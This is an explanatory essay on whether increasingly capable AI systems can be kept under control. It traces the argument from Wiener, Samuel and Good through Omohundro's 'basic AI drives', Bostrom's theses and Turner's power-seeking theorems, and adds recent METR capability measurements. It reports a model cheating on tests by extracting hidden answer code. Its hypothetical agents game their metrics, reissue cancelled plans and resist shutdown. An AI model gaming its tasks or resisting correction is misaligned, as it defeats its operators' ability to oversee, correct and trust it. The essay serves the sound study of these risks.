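# Can increasingly capable AI systems be kept under control? The early warnings, the doubts and the research that followed

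## What controlling an AI system means, and why capability might make it harder

Controlling an artificial intelligence (AI) system means being able to see what it is doing, stop it and change it, soon enough to make a difference. People take this ability for granted with most software. An operator can close a program, and a programmer can correct it, without the program interfering. Since 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the point in the journal *Science*, some researchers have warned that people may lose this ability as machines become more capable. Others have replied that the worry is based on a confusion, that it is far too early, or that ordinary engineering will deal with the problem.

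In this debate, capability means what a system can get done, measured by the difficulty and length of the tasks it completes. An agent is a system that chooses actions over time in pursuit of an objective. The objective is whatever its choices actually aim at, which may differ from what its designers intended. These definitions don't imply wishes or consciousness. The British statistician I. J. Good wrote in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and that this is enough for practical purposes.

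Loss of control means that people can no longer stop or correct a system, or can do so only at extreme cost. If a system oversteps its instructions and its operators then shut it down, the system has failed, perhaps badly, but they have not lost control of it in this sense. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, which more than 100 independent experts helped guide, found early signs of some relevant capabilities in current systems, though not at levels that could enable a loss of control. The report called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous", according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*.

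### Three conditions of control

To control an AI system, people must know what it is doing and be able to intervene in time, and the system must not work against the intervention.

Suppose a courier company hands its route planning to an agent. The managers want every customer to get parcels promptly, but they build the agent to minimize average delivery time, which counts only parcels that have arrived. The agent can therefore do well by putting off deliveries to outlying farms indefinitely, since a parcel that never arrives never enters the average. If all three conditions hold, the problem is minor. A dispatcher notices the farm parcels piling up, suspends the agent and plans the day's routes by hand while a programmer fixes the formula.

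Suppose, though, that the dispatcher sees only the average, which is excellent. The suspend button works and the agent would not try to stop anyone from pressing it, but nobody has a reason to press it until a farmer calls to complain.

Or suppose the dispatcher can inspect every route and sees at six in the morning that today's plan strands a box of insulin, but only the software's supplier can suspend the agent, and the supplier opens at nine. The failure is worse if the company has let go of everyone who could plan routes by hand, because stopping the agent then means stopping deliveries. In both cases the dispatcher has all the information needed and the agent doesn't resist, but the company has no practical way to intervene.

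In the last case, the dispatcher sees the bad routes and cancels them with a command that works, but the agent, which has permission to issue routes, reissues them after each cancellation. A cancellation lowers the agent's score just as a closed bridge does, so the agent plans around both the dispatcher and the bridge. It needs no fear or hostility to do this. The agent lacks what researchers call corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept, or even assist, its operators' attempts to correct it or shut it down.

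Engineers have long experience with instruments that fail to show a fault and switches that are hard to reach. They have much less experience with a device that might use its planning ability to interfere with its own repair, which a faulty lift cannot do. Capability can also weaken the other two conditions even if the system doesn't resist. When an agent plans well for ten thousand vans, no dispatcher can check its plans, and a company that profits from them gradually loses the ability to plan without it.

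### The worry as an argument

The basic worry has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Designers will sometimes give agents the wrong objective.
2. A capable agent pursues its objective effectively, whether or not the objective is the right one.
3. Correction obstructs the pursuit of the objective that the agent already has.
4. Therefore capability can turn an error that people could easily fix into one that is hard to fix.

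Some invented numbers illustrate the middle of the argument. Suppose the courier agent scores 100 for the day if it runs without interruption and 40 if the dispatcher suspends it, and let *p* be the probability of suspension. If the agent does nothing about the dispatcher, its average score is 100 − 60*p*. Suppose it could also make the suspension ineffective, which would lower its score by five points. That would guarantee a score of 95, which is better than the average whenever *p* is greater than one in twelve. A more capable agent has this choice, but an agent too limited to find the option, or without the access to carry it out, does not, so its error stays fixable. Nobody wrote anything into the formula to reward or penalize self-protection. The claim that agents with very different goals would share incentives of this sort is called instrumental convergence.

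Few doubters deny that designers get objectives wrong, since current systems provide examples. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same standard set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's staff wanted the model to solve the problems, but cheating was a way to score well without doing so. They cautioned that the prompts in the test may influence how often this happens. Someone who trusts ordinary engineering can point out that testing revealed the behaviour, although a count of detected cheating leaves out any that went undetected.

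Critics object more to the premise that a capable agent pursues its objective effectively. One reply is that machines capable enough for this to matter are a long way off. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, says today's systems are "nowhere near matching or exceeding the general capabilities of humans", and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects a comprehensive match to take years, if not decades. Both made these comments in September 2026, in CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. This reply concerns only when such machines will arrive, so it doesn't refute the argument. A more radical reply is that a capable machine need not pursue anything single-mindedly, or that one clever enough to outwit its operators would also understand what they meant.

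Other doubters dispute the premise about correction. They argue that a machine has no interest in continuing to run unless someone builds one in, and that designers who foresee the problem can choose an objective that correction does not obstruct. Still others accept every premise but resist the conclusion, on the grounds that people's tools for monitoring and stopping machines will improve as well. The argument leaves some room for this view because it concludes only that capability *can* make errors hard to fix.

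### Butler, Turing and Good

The worry is older than computers. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter of June 1863 to The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, the young English writer Samuel Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life. He suggested that people breed them by keeping the useful ones, and keep adding to their "self-regulating, self-acting power". He expected the machines to treat people kindly rather than revolt, much as people treat horses and dogs, because they would need people to feed them, mend them and build their offspring. He was alarmed, or pretended to be, by human dependence, with more people every day spending their lives in the service of machinery. He closed with a call to destroy every machine, and added that if his readers found this impossible, it proved that their servitude had already begun. The letter is half a joke, but it also fairly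 describes the courier company that now depends too heavily on its system to press the button.

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had Butler in mind when he argued in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". In a radio broadcast the same year, he said that even if people could keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the species should feel greatly humbled (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He thought such machines "remote" but "not astronomically remote", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*.

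It is unclear how seriously Turing meant this. An essay on the blog of Oxford University Press (2018) treats the remarks as mockery of the alarmists, because Turing cited Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* and added that a similar humiliation threatens us from the pig or the rat. The essay may be right about the tone, but the words "even if" still leave open whether the switch would be enough.

Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, turned the thought into an argument. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he observed that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, and that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In his best-known version of the argument, from 1965, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that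 "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

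Later writers often drop that proviso, as Gizmodo pointed out. They also drop the chapter's opening sentence, in which Good held that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good wanted it built, but his condition was demanding. The machine would have to help its operators control it, not merely fail to resist, and people would have to take advice on control from the same machine they were trying to control. He also misjudged the timing, guessing in his 1962 essay that all this would happen in 1978.

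An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which machines design better machines. Progress accelerates if each generation shortens the wait for the next, but slows down if every improvement makes the next one much harder to find. Acceleration would make control harder because operators need time to correct faults. Those who need a month to find and repair one would be in trouble if the system redesigned itself twice in that time.

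There is now some evidence on the early part of the loop. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research, but called that figure very uncertain.

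Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano read the public record differently, and think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. The researcher Tom Davidson accepts METR's estimate, and concluded in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that AI may fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. But he moved only moderately towards expecting an explosion, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back the feedback loop.

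### How fast capability has moved

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, a widely shared measure of capability. METR times skilled people on self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then runs an AI agent on the same tasks. It fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which that chance is one half. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended; agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people. The people METR times are also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire two hours, and someone experienced in that particular work might need far less time.

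| Model | Year | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

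The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's (2026) January revision of the measure, before a March correction shifted its estimates somewhat. From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon grew more than 270-fold in about three years. Since 2019 it has doubled roughly every seven months; counting only from 2024, the January revision gives a doubling time of 89 days.

The highest figures in the table are not reliable as exact numbers. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it noted on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, because too few of them are hard. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those; the rest are estimates. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the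 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally either. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) attributed the very wide interval around that figure to the model having nearly exhausted the test. The result for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how METR detected and scored the model's cheating.

METR responded in November 2026 with a new set of longer, more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models remained weaker at work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. They still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline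 above the bar" on this kind of task, whereas models from a year earlier had been "clearly below" it.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tests and work is much wider than that. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. It calculates that models succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart give figures 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference arises because the companies' experts know their projects and so finish tasks faster than METR's testers, but METR's own adjustment for this was at most tenfold. According to Naam, the task length at OpenAI grew between June and October 2026, but far more slowly than the extrapolations predict.

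## Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel in Science, 1960

By 1960, a computer program could beat its own programmer at checkers. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) took that program as evidence that people could lose control of machines they had built. Wiener was a professor of mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He gave the argument as a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* printed it in May 1960. In September the same journal published a refutation by Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program.

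Wiener rejected the popular saying that nothing can come out of a machine which nobody has put into it. Taken literally, the saying is only about where a machine's behaviour comes from, but people also drew a conclusion about control from it. They thought that because they had made the machine, they could step in or change its policy whenever they liked, and that Butler's prediction that machines might take over was nonsense. Wiener rejected this conclusion too, and he could have done so without rejecting the saying. A machine might do only what follows from its program and still act too fast, or too obscurely, for anyone to step in.

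### The program that beat its programmer

Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) explained how the program chose its moves. It usually looked three moves ahead at the opening, and could look up to 20 ahead when captures were pending. It scored each position it could reach by multiplying features of the board, such as its lead in pieces, by weights and adding the results. Then it worked backwards from the scores to choose a move, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program.

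Wiener was interested in learning that changed the weights. In an example with invented numbers, a capture wins one piece but leaves the program with three fewer possible moves. If a piece counts for ten and a possible move for two, the capture scores 10 − 6 = 4, and the program prefers it to a quiet move that scores zero. If the record of past games then leads the program to raise the value of a possible move to four, the same capture scores 10 − 12 = −2, and the program declines it even though nobody has given it a new instruction about captures.

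Samuel gave the program the rules of the game, a sense of direction and a list of features that might matter. He did not specify the correct weights or, for most features, whether they helped or hurt. He reported that after 8 or 10 hours of machine play, the program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. Wiener put the time at 10 to 20 hours and concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

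The claim depends heavily on the word "completely". Samuel could still switch the program off whenever he liked, and he had lost only the ability to outplay it and to know in advance what it would do. Wiener himself found these machines clumsy in the endgame and no better than fair amateurs at chess, and he expected the brain to remain superior at some level for a long time. He later said in a U.S. News & World Report interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?* (1964), that the program had beaten its inventor systematically only "until he learned a little more about checkers". The victory is therefore weak evidence that anyone was losing control, but much better evidence against the popular conclusion, because Samuel had written the program without knowing how it would play.

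### Stopping a machine in time

Wiener granted that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build, but he worried that the machine might have finished its task by then. A person controls something by acting, observing the effect and adjusting the next action, a process engineers call feedback. If the observation comes too late, control fails even if the means of acting work perfectly.

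Wiener compared the owner of an automatic bottle factory to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand because he no longer senses his body's position. If the factory is programmed for maximum productivity, the owner may not learn that the bottles are unsaleable until six months after he should have stopped production. By then the stock has bankrupted him, even though the switch for turning off the factory worked the whole time.

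Suppose, for illustration, that a machine takes 1,000 irreversible actions an hour and its operators need seven hours to notice a fault and decide to stop it. Even if the stop button works instantly, the machine will take 7,000 actions before it stops. A machine twice as fast would take 14,000 in the same time, and its operators would have to notice and decide within three and a half hours to keep the number at 7,000. With a machine ten times as fast as the first, they would have 42 minutes.

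The damage depends on the machine's speed multiplied by the people's delay. This is why Wiener wanted human understanding to develop in step with the machine's performance. His argument requires only that the machine be faster than its operators, not that it be cleverer than them or oppose them.

Some people replied that they could always turn a learning machine off. In the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), Wiener answered "But can we?" and pointed out that they would first need to know that the danger point had come. He was worried that an operator who could turn the machine off would see no reason to, not that the machine would stop them.

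Engineers can change several of the numbers in this argument. They can limit the machine to 100 actions an hour, which cuts the total before the stop to 700, or hold its actions in a queue for a day so that people can still cancel them. Both measures sacrifice some of the speed the owner bought the machine for. An automatic monitor sacrifices less because it works at the machine's pace, but someone has to decide beforehand what it should watch. An alarm on the factory's bank balance would have saved the owner, but one that counted cracked bottles would not have gone off before the bankruptcy. Engineers can therefore do a lot about the delay, provided they work on the flow of information as well as on the switch.

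### The purpose put into the machine

When people cannot step in, what they asked for at the start matters a great deal. Wiener thought learning machines would probably one day decide when to push the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine could not learn from real wars, because the number needed to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity. Its builders would have to train it on war games, whose rules define what counts as winning. If those rules differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country.

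Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the game awards ten points for every enemy base the machine destroys and deducts one for every city its own side loses. A strategy that destroys nine bases and loses sixty cities scores 30 points. A cautious strategy that destroys two bases and loses no cities scores 20. The machine will give up the sixty cities, because the people who wrote the rules included a penalty for losing cities but set it too low.

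Wiener also compared the machine to a slave. An owner wants a slave to be intelligent enough to be useful, but also subservient, and Wiener held that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He imagined a Roman master who ended up following the wishes of his slave, a Greek philosopher cleverer than he was. As machines work at a higher level, he wrote, the dominance of machines that Butler foresaw comes nearer.

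This is the weakest of Wiener's arguments. The Greek had wishes of his own before any Roman bought him, whereas a checkers program has only the aims it was programmed with. A more modest reading of the comparison is that a master who relies on a slave's judgment because it is better than his own has trouble telling whether the advice serves him. The same difficulty arises with machines, even if they have no wish for freedom. But Wiener wrote of domination, so a critic could fairly take him to be making a stronger claim.

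Wiener concludes that if people use a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". They must get the purpose right the first time, because they cannot fix even a small error in it later, as they could with a machine they were still able to correct.

To show how hard that is, Wiener retold W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. He receives the £200 from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener urged scientists to imagine as fully as they could where the new techniques might lead, and warned them against assuming that using new powers faster is always better, but he offered no method for getting a purpose right.

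### Samuel's refutation

Samuel's reply appeared on 16 September 1960. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and does not possess a will. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer*, an essay with little sympathy for Wiener, quotes the next words more fully: "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". Samuel made an exception only for infrequent malfunctions.

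He then argued that a machine's apparent intentions are either those of the programmer, "as specified in advance", or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer also specified. In his view, a machine cannot act until someone has told it how to proceed. Anyone who thinks otherwise, he argued, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

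Few people were better qualified than Samuel to say what a learning program could do. According to the *AI Magazine* obituary *Arthur Samuel*, nobody did better work than he did between 1949 and the late 1960s on making computers learn from experience.

Samuel's reply weakens the slave comparison because it counters the picture of a servant that grows clever and begins to want its freedom. It also rightly holds people responsible. If a factory makes too many bottles, somebody chose output as its goal. But Wiener did not have to choose between magic and a mechanical view of people, because his arguments about delay and purpose assume nothing about a will. The overproduction bankrupts the factory's owner whether or not the factory has one.

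### Whether "derived intentions" answer Wiener

Samuel's own program had what he called intermediate goals. It could rarely look ahead to the end of a game, so it aimed for a lead in pieces or, when it could not find a way to get one, a better position. These goals served the larger goal of winning, fit his description of subsidiary intentions well, and were harmless.

People don't automatically know what follows from the rules they write. A student who copies out the axioms of geometry has, in one sense, written down every theorem, but may still find most of them surprising. Samuel was right that a program's behaviour derives from its instructions. To refute Wiener on control, he would also need to show that the programmer can foresee that behaviour, or at least notice it in time. The courier agent that reissues cancelled routes has a derived intention in Samuel's sense, but its managers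 never meant it to have one.

Samuel had already described a small case of this kind. His program's scoring formula included a term that rewarded a lead in pieces. He noted that if someone reversed the sign of that term, the program would play "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces. Learning would not correct the mistake but would make the program better at giving its pieces away. He therefore insisted that the experimenter must set the sign as part of defining the machine's task. Such a program would not be malfunctioning, and everything it did would derive from what its programmer had put in, but it would do the opposite of what anyone who wanted to win at checkers had in mind.

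In Samuel's defence, this mistake is easy to catch. The program took about 30 seconds over a move, so its programmer would see it throwing away pieces within minutes, change one sign and start a new game with nothing lost. Samuel also pointed out that a programmer who did not know the right sign could find it by testing. Mistakes in checkers are unusually easy to recover from, because results come quickly, there is a clear winner and every game starts with a fresh board. Recovery would be harder in Wiener's bottle factory and impossible with his war machine. Much of the disagreement depends on how many of the jobs people give to machines resemble checkers.

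Wiener saw literal obedience as the danger and had never thought that machines disobey. In a 1949 draft article for *The New York Times*, quoted by Pessimists Archive, he predicted that machines would do what people asked for, even when people should have asked for something else. When Samuel insisted that a machine's intentions come from its programmer, he was restating one of Wiener's premises and conceding his point about purpose. Samuel's remarks about the will do not address the delay before an operator notices that something is wrong.

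Wiener came closest to a direct answer in a later book, *God and Golem, Inc.* He credited the checkers program to Samuel and asked whether any creator can play a significant game with his own creature. His example was God's contest with the Devil in the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*. Wiener argued that, although the contest looks absurd because the Devil seems to derive all his power from God, it is real if God is less than absolutely omnipotent, and God may lose it. The same reasoning applies to a programmer, whose knowledge has obvious limits.

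Another difficulty for Samuel's position appeared only much later. His 1959 paper distinguished two ways to make a machine learn. One was to design a highly organized program for a single task, as he did. The other was to start with a randomly connected network and shape its behaviour by reward and punishment, which he thought was a long way from practical use. Today's language models are neural networks, much closer to the second approach. Their developers write the training procedure and choose the data, which together produce the model's behaviour, but nobody writes the rules by which the finished model answers a question. The phrase "rules specified by the programmer" therefore describes a language model less well than it described Samuel's checkers program.

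### What the two men said later

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man" and expected it to reduce unemployment from new technology rather than add to it.

Wiener's tone in 1964 was less alarming than the article's, though his warnings were much the same. He told U.S. News & World Report that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". If people let machines become smarter than humans, he said, the result would be suicide, not assassination. He dismissed robots taking over the earth as science fiction, unless people decided to leave everything to "Tin Mike". He said machines would not declare war unless people created a set-up in which they could. A better use for computers in a crisis, he said, was to work out what would happen if someone pushed the button under many different circumstances,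 and above all when not to push it.

Samuel returned to the subject in March 1981, in comments on Wiener's much earlier paper *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. Samuel (1981) praised that paper as level-headed but wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He thought Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified and that the computer had contributed a great deal to human progress. In what appears to be an earlier draft, he also wrote that people who share Wiener's view do science and civilization a disservice by blaming the computer for human failings.

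The two men agreed more than this language suggests. In 1952 Wiener had written that the dangers of the machine did not come from an independent will but merely embodied "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel quoted and endorsed the sentence, and Wiener made a very similar point about laziness in 1964. Both thought the fault lay with people. Samuel took this as a reason to stop worrying about the machine, but it made Wiener worry more, because a fast machine can carry out a foolish instruction many times before anyone reconsiders it.

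The two decades of experience that Samuel cited are some evidence for his view, since computers had spread widely by 1981 without the disasters that Wiener feared. But Samuel also observed in the same comments that people mainly used computers to store and process information, and a clerk who gets a wrong figure from a computer can usually check it before acting on it. Wiener's warning concerned machines that act on their own, faster than people can intervene, and Samuel noted that the chief example, the automatic factory, was still not fully realized.

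## The 2008 argument that capable agents will resist being stopped

Samuel had accepted that a machine can have subsidiary intentions derived from its programmer's. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that one of these intentions will usually be to stay switched on. He worried that the machine would stop people from switching it off, whereas Wiener had worried that people would try too late.

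Omohundro posted *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) online in November 2007 and published it in a conference volume in February 2008. He claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, even those with harmless goals, will develop certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

### The chess robot

Omohundro presented the argument in a talk in Memphis in March 2008 and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). His example was a robot that exists to play chess. He said that unless its builders design it very carefully, it will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

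He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. The definition applied to any goal, and to systems built from either neural networks or theorem provers. He then derived the drives.

A game-playing robot has a strong reason to make its own software more efficient, because it will play better in every later game. But a careless change could alter its goal, and it would then play badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. It therefore has reason to study its own workings and clarify its goal before changing itself.

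A capable agent also has reason to make its preferences consistent. Suppose that someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person will drive from city to city, burning fuel, and end up back at the start. Omohundro appealed to a theorem from economics that an agent can be exploited through flaws like this unless it acts as if it were maximizing expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for such flaws and remove them, unless doing so took too many resources.

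Once the robot has a clear measure of success, it will protect that measure, because it would win fewer games of chess if somebody reprogrammed it to value checkers. It will protect itself for the same reason, even if nobody has programmed it to fear death. It can't play chess once someone turns it off, so any action that lets this happen scores very badly by its own measure. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later made the same point in Scientific American with a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot will also try to get more space, time, energy and matter, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more of them.

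Omohundro doubted that builders could prevent any of this by forbidding it. He said that a system with a reason to modify itself "will treat any barriers as problems to solve", much as the courier agent plans around its dispatcher.

The step about consistency is the weakest. Circular preferences harm an agent only if it meets opponents who exploit them or situations where they lead to losses, and removing every inconsistency takes effort. But the argument for self-protection doesn't depend on that step. To have a reason to protect itself, a chess-playing robot only needs to compare a future in which it is running with one in which it is off, and prefer the one in which it plays more chess.

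To have a reason to resist being stopped, an agent must be able to compare being stopped with continuing to run, and most chess programs can't. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), an essay on a Utrecht University website, argues that a program's goal has meaning only within the set of options its makers defined. A chess program searches through board positions. Extra computing power lets it search more of them, but none of them represents the program being switched off. This objection works well for game-playing programs like Samuel's checkers program, but it is weaker for an agent that can run commands on a computer, because that agent's options may include stopping the process that would shut it down.

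An agent's reason to resist being stopped also depends on its goal. In a later version of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013), the robot's goal is to win as many games as possible against good players, which it can never complete. A robot built to win one game this evening would have a reason to keep running until the game ended, but Omohundro identified no reason for it to continue after that.

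### What Bostrom added

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, restated the argument as two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent with almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could be very good at all three and still care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

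This addresses a gap in Omohundro's case, which doesn't explain why a machine clever enough to outwit its operators wouldn't also see that chess isn't worth stealing for. Bostrom argued that an agent can understand what people value without being motivated by it. He thought this would hold even if there were moral facts that any fully rational being would act on, because a machine might plan very well and still lack the ability to grasp such facts. But the thesis concerns only which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build.

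Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, replaced Omohundro's drives. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people file tax returns because not filing would get in the way of other things they want, he noted, but nobody says they have a drive to do it. He listed five goals that would help with almost any final goal: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

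Bostrom's version gave survival less importance. Software can copy itself, so an agent might accept the end of one copy if another copy with the same goal carried on. He therefore thought that keeping the goal intact was in a sense more fundamental than staying alive. If he was right, an agent has more reason to resist an operator who tries to correct its goal than one who only switches off a copy. He also noted exceptions in which an agent might change its own goals, for example to become a partner that others can trust or because somebody else cares what its goals are.

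Bostrom also didn't think a modest goal would always be safe. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then count them repeatedly, since each check would make it slightly more certain that it had succeeded. It could keep gathering resources for more checks indefinitely. Bostrom added the condition that nothing else the agent could do would have a higher expected utility, so even a small penalty for continued activity would eventually end the checking.

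His most troubling point for anyone who tests AI systems was that an agent's good behaviour may not last. An agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi may cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields the most digits. If its situation changes and it expects to calculate more digits without them, it will stop cooperating, even though its goal is the same.

### Counting the objectives that favour survival

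Some AI researchers suspected that this argument merely projected human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues left instincts out of their analysis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, posted in 2019 and published in 2021. They asked how many of the possible objectives in a given environment are best achieved by avoiding shutdown.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in the study of learning machines. The environment has a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. In each state the agent picks an action, which takes it to another state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The result about shutdown concerns perfectly patient agents, which maximize their average reward over unlimited time. The average depends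 only on where the agent ends up, because any rewards it collects on the way eventually make no difference.

The proof relies on a symmetry. If a reward function makes shutdown the best place to end up, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for some other state in which the agent could remain makes that other state best. Every reward function that makes shutdown best therefore has a counterpart that makes another state best, and it has several counterparts if there are several other places to end up. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among all the rearrangements of a reward function. Shutdown can't win the vote, and with two or more alternatives it can lose outright. Their main theorem extends the idea to groups of states. If the states that one choice leads to include a matching copy of everything the other choice leads to, the first choice is best for at least as many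 rearrangements.

In a simplified case, an agent chooses between shutdown and *k* other end states, and each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Whatever the shape of that distribution, each of the *k* + 1 states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent avoids shutdown in *k*/(*k* + 1) of the draws. With three alternatives, it avoids shutdown 75 percent of the time, and with 99 alternatives, 99 percent of the time.

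These percentages reflect only the number of alternatives. An agent that chose among the four states at random would also avoid shutdown 75 percent of the time, and the optimal agent avoids each of the other three states just as often. Capability matters when the choice comes up repeatedly. The random agent will eventually choose shutdown, whereas an optimal agent whose objective ranks shutdown below another state will refuse it every time, and will give up some reward to keep the option it prefers.

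Turner and colleagues define power as an agent's average ability to achieve goals across many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state that lets the agent choose between two permanent resting places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. But the optimal action doesn't always lead to more power. In one of the paper's examples, going north gives access to three end states, while going north-east gives access to only two of them. Going north leads to a power of 3/4 rather than 2/3, but it is the best move for only a third of the reward functions because it is a detour for the rest.

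### Whether training resembles a random draw

Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers don't choose an AI system's objective at random and usually try to specify a good reward function, but added that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal, that agents in most real tasks see only part of their surroundings, and that the theorems don't prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

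The gap between learned and optimal policies may matter least of these. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the theory in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) to a wide range of agents whose choices can be redirected by changing a setting, whether or not they choose well. Suppose the agent in the toy case picks the best of the four end states six times in ten and otherwise picks at random. It still avoids shutdown in 75 percent of draws, because its mistakes favour no state over any other. A bias towards some states, such as a trained habit of obeying stop commands, would change the figure.

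So the argument depends mostly on the random draw. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar proposed a way to apply the draw to trained agents. Their model, as the philosopher David Thorstad describes it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), assumes that training makes an agent perform optimally in the states it has visited, and that it is equally likely to have learned any objective that fits this record. The agent then reaches a new state, where it can shut down or move on to other states it has never seen. Training doesn't determine the rewards for these options, so they can again be swapped. If the agent is sufficiently patient, every objective that favours shutdown has an equally likely counterpart that opposes it, and the number of counterparts grows with the number of states in which the agent could keep operating. The model still assumes that the agent acts optimally on whatever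 objective it has learned.

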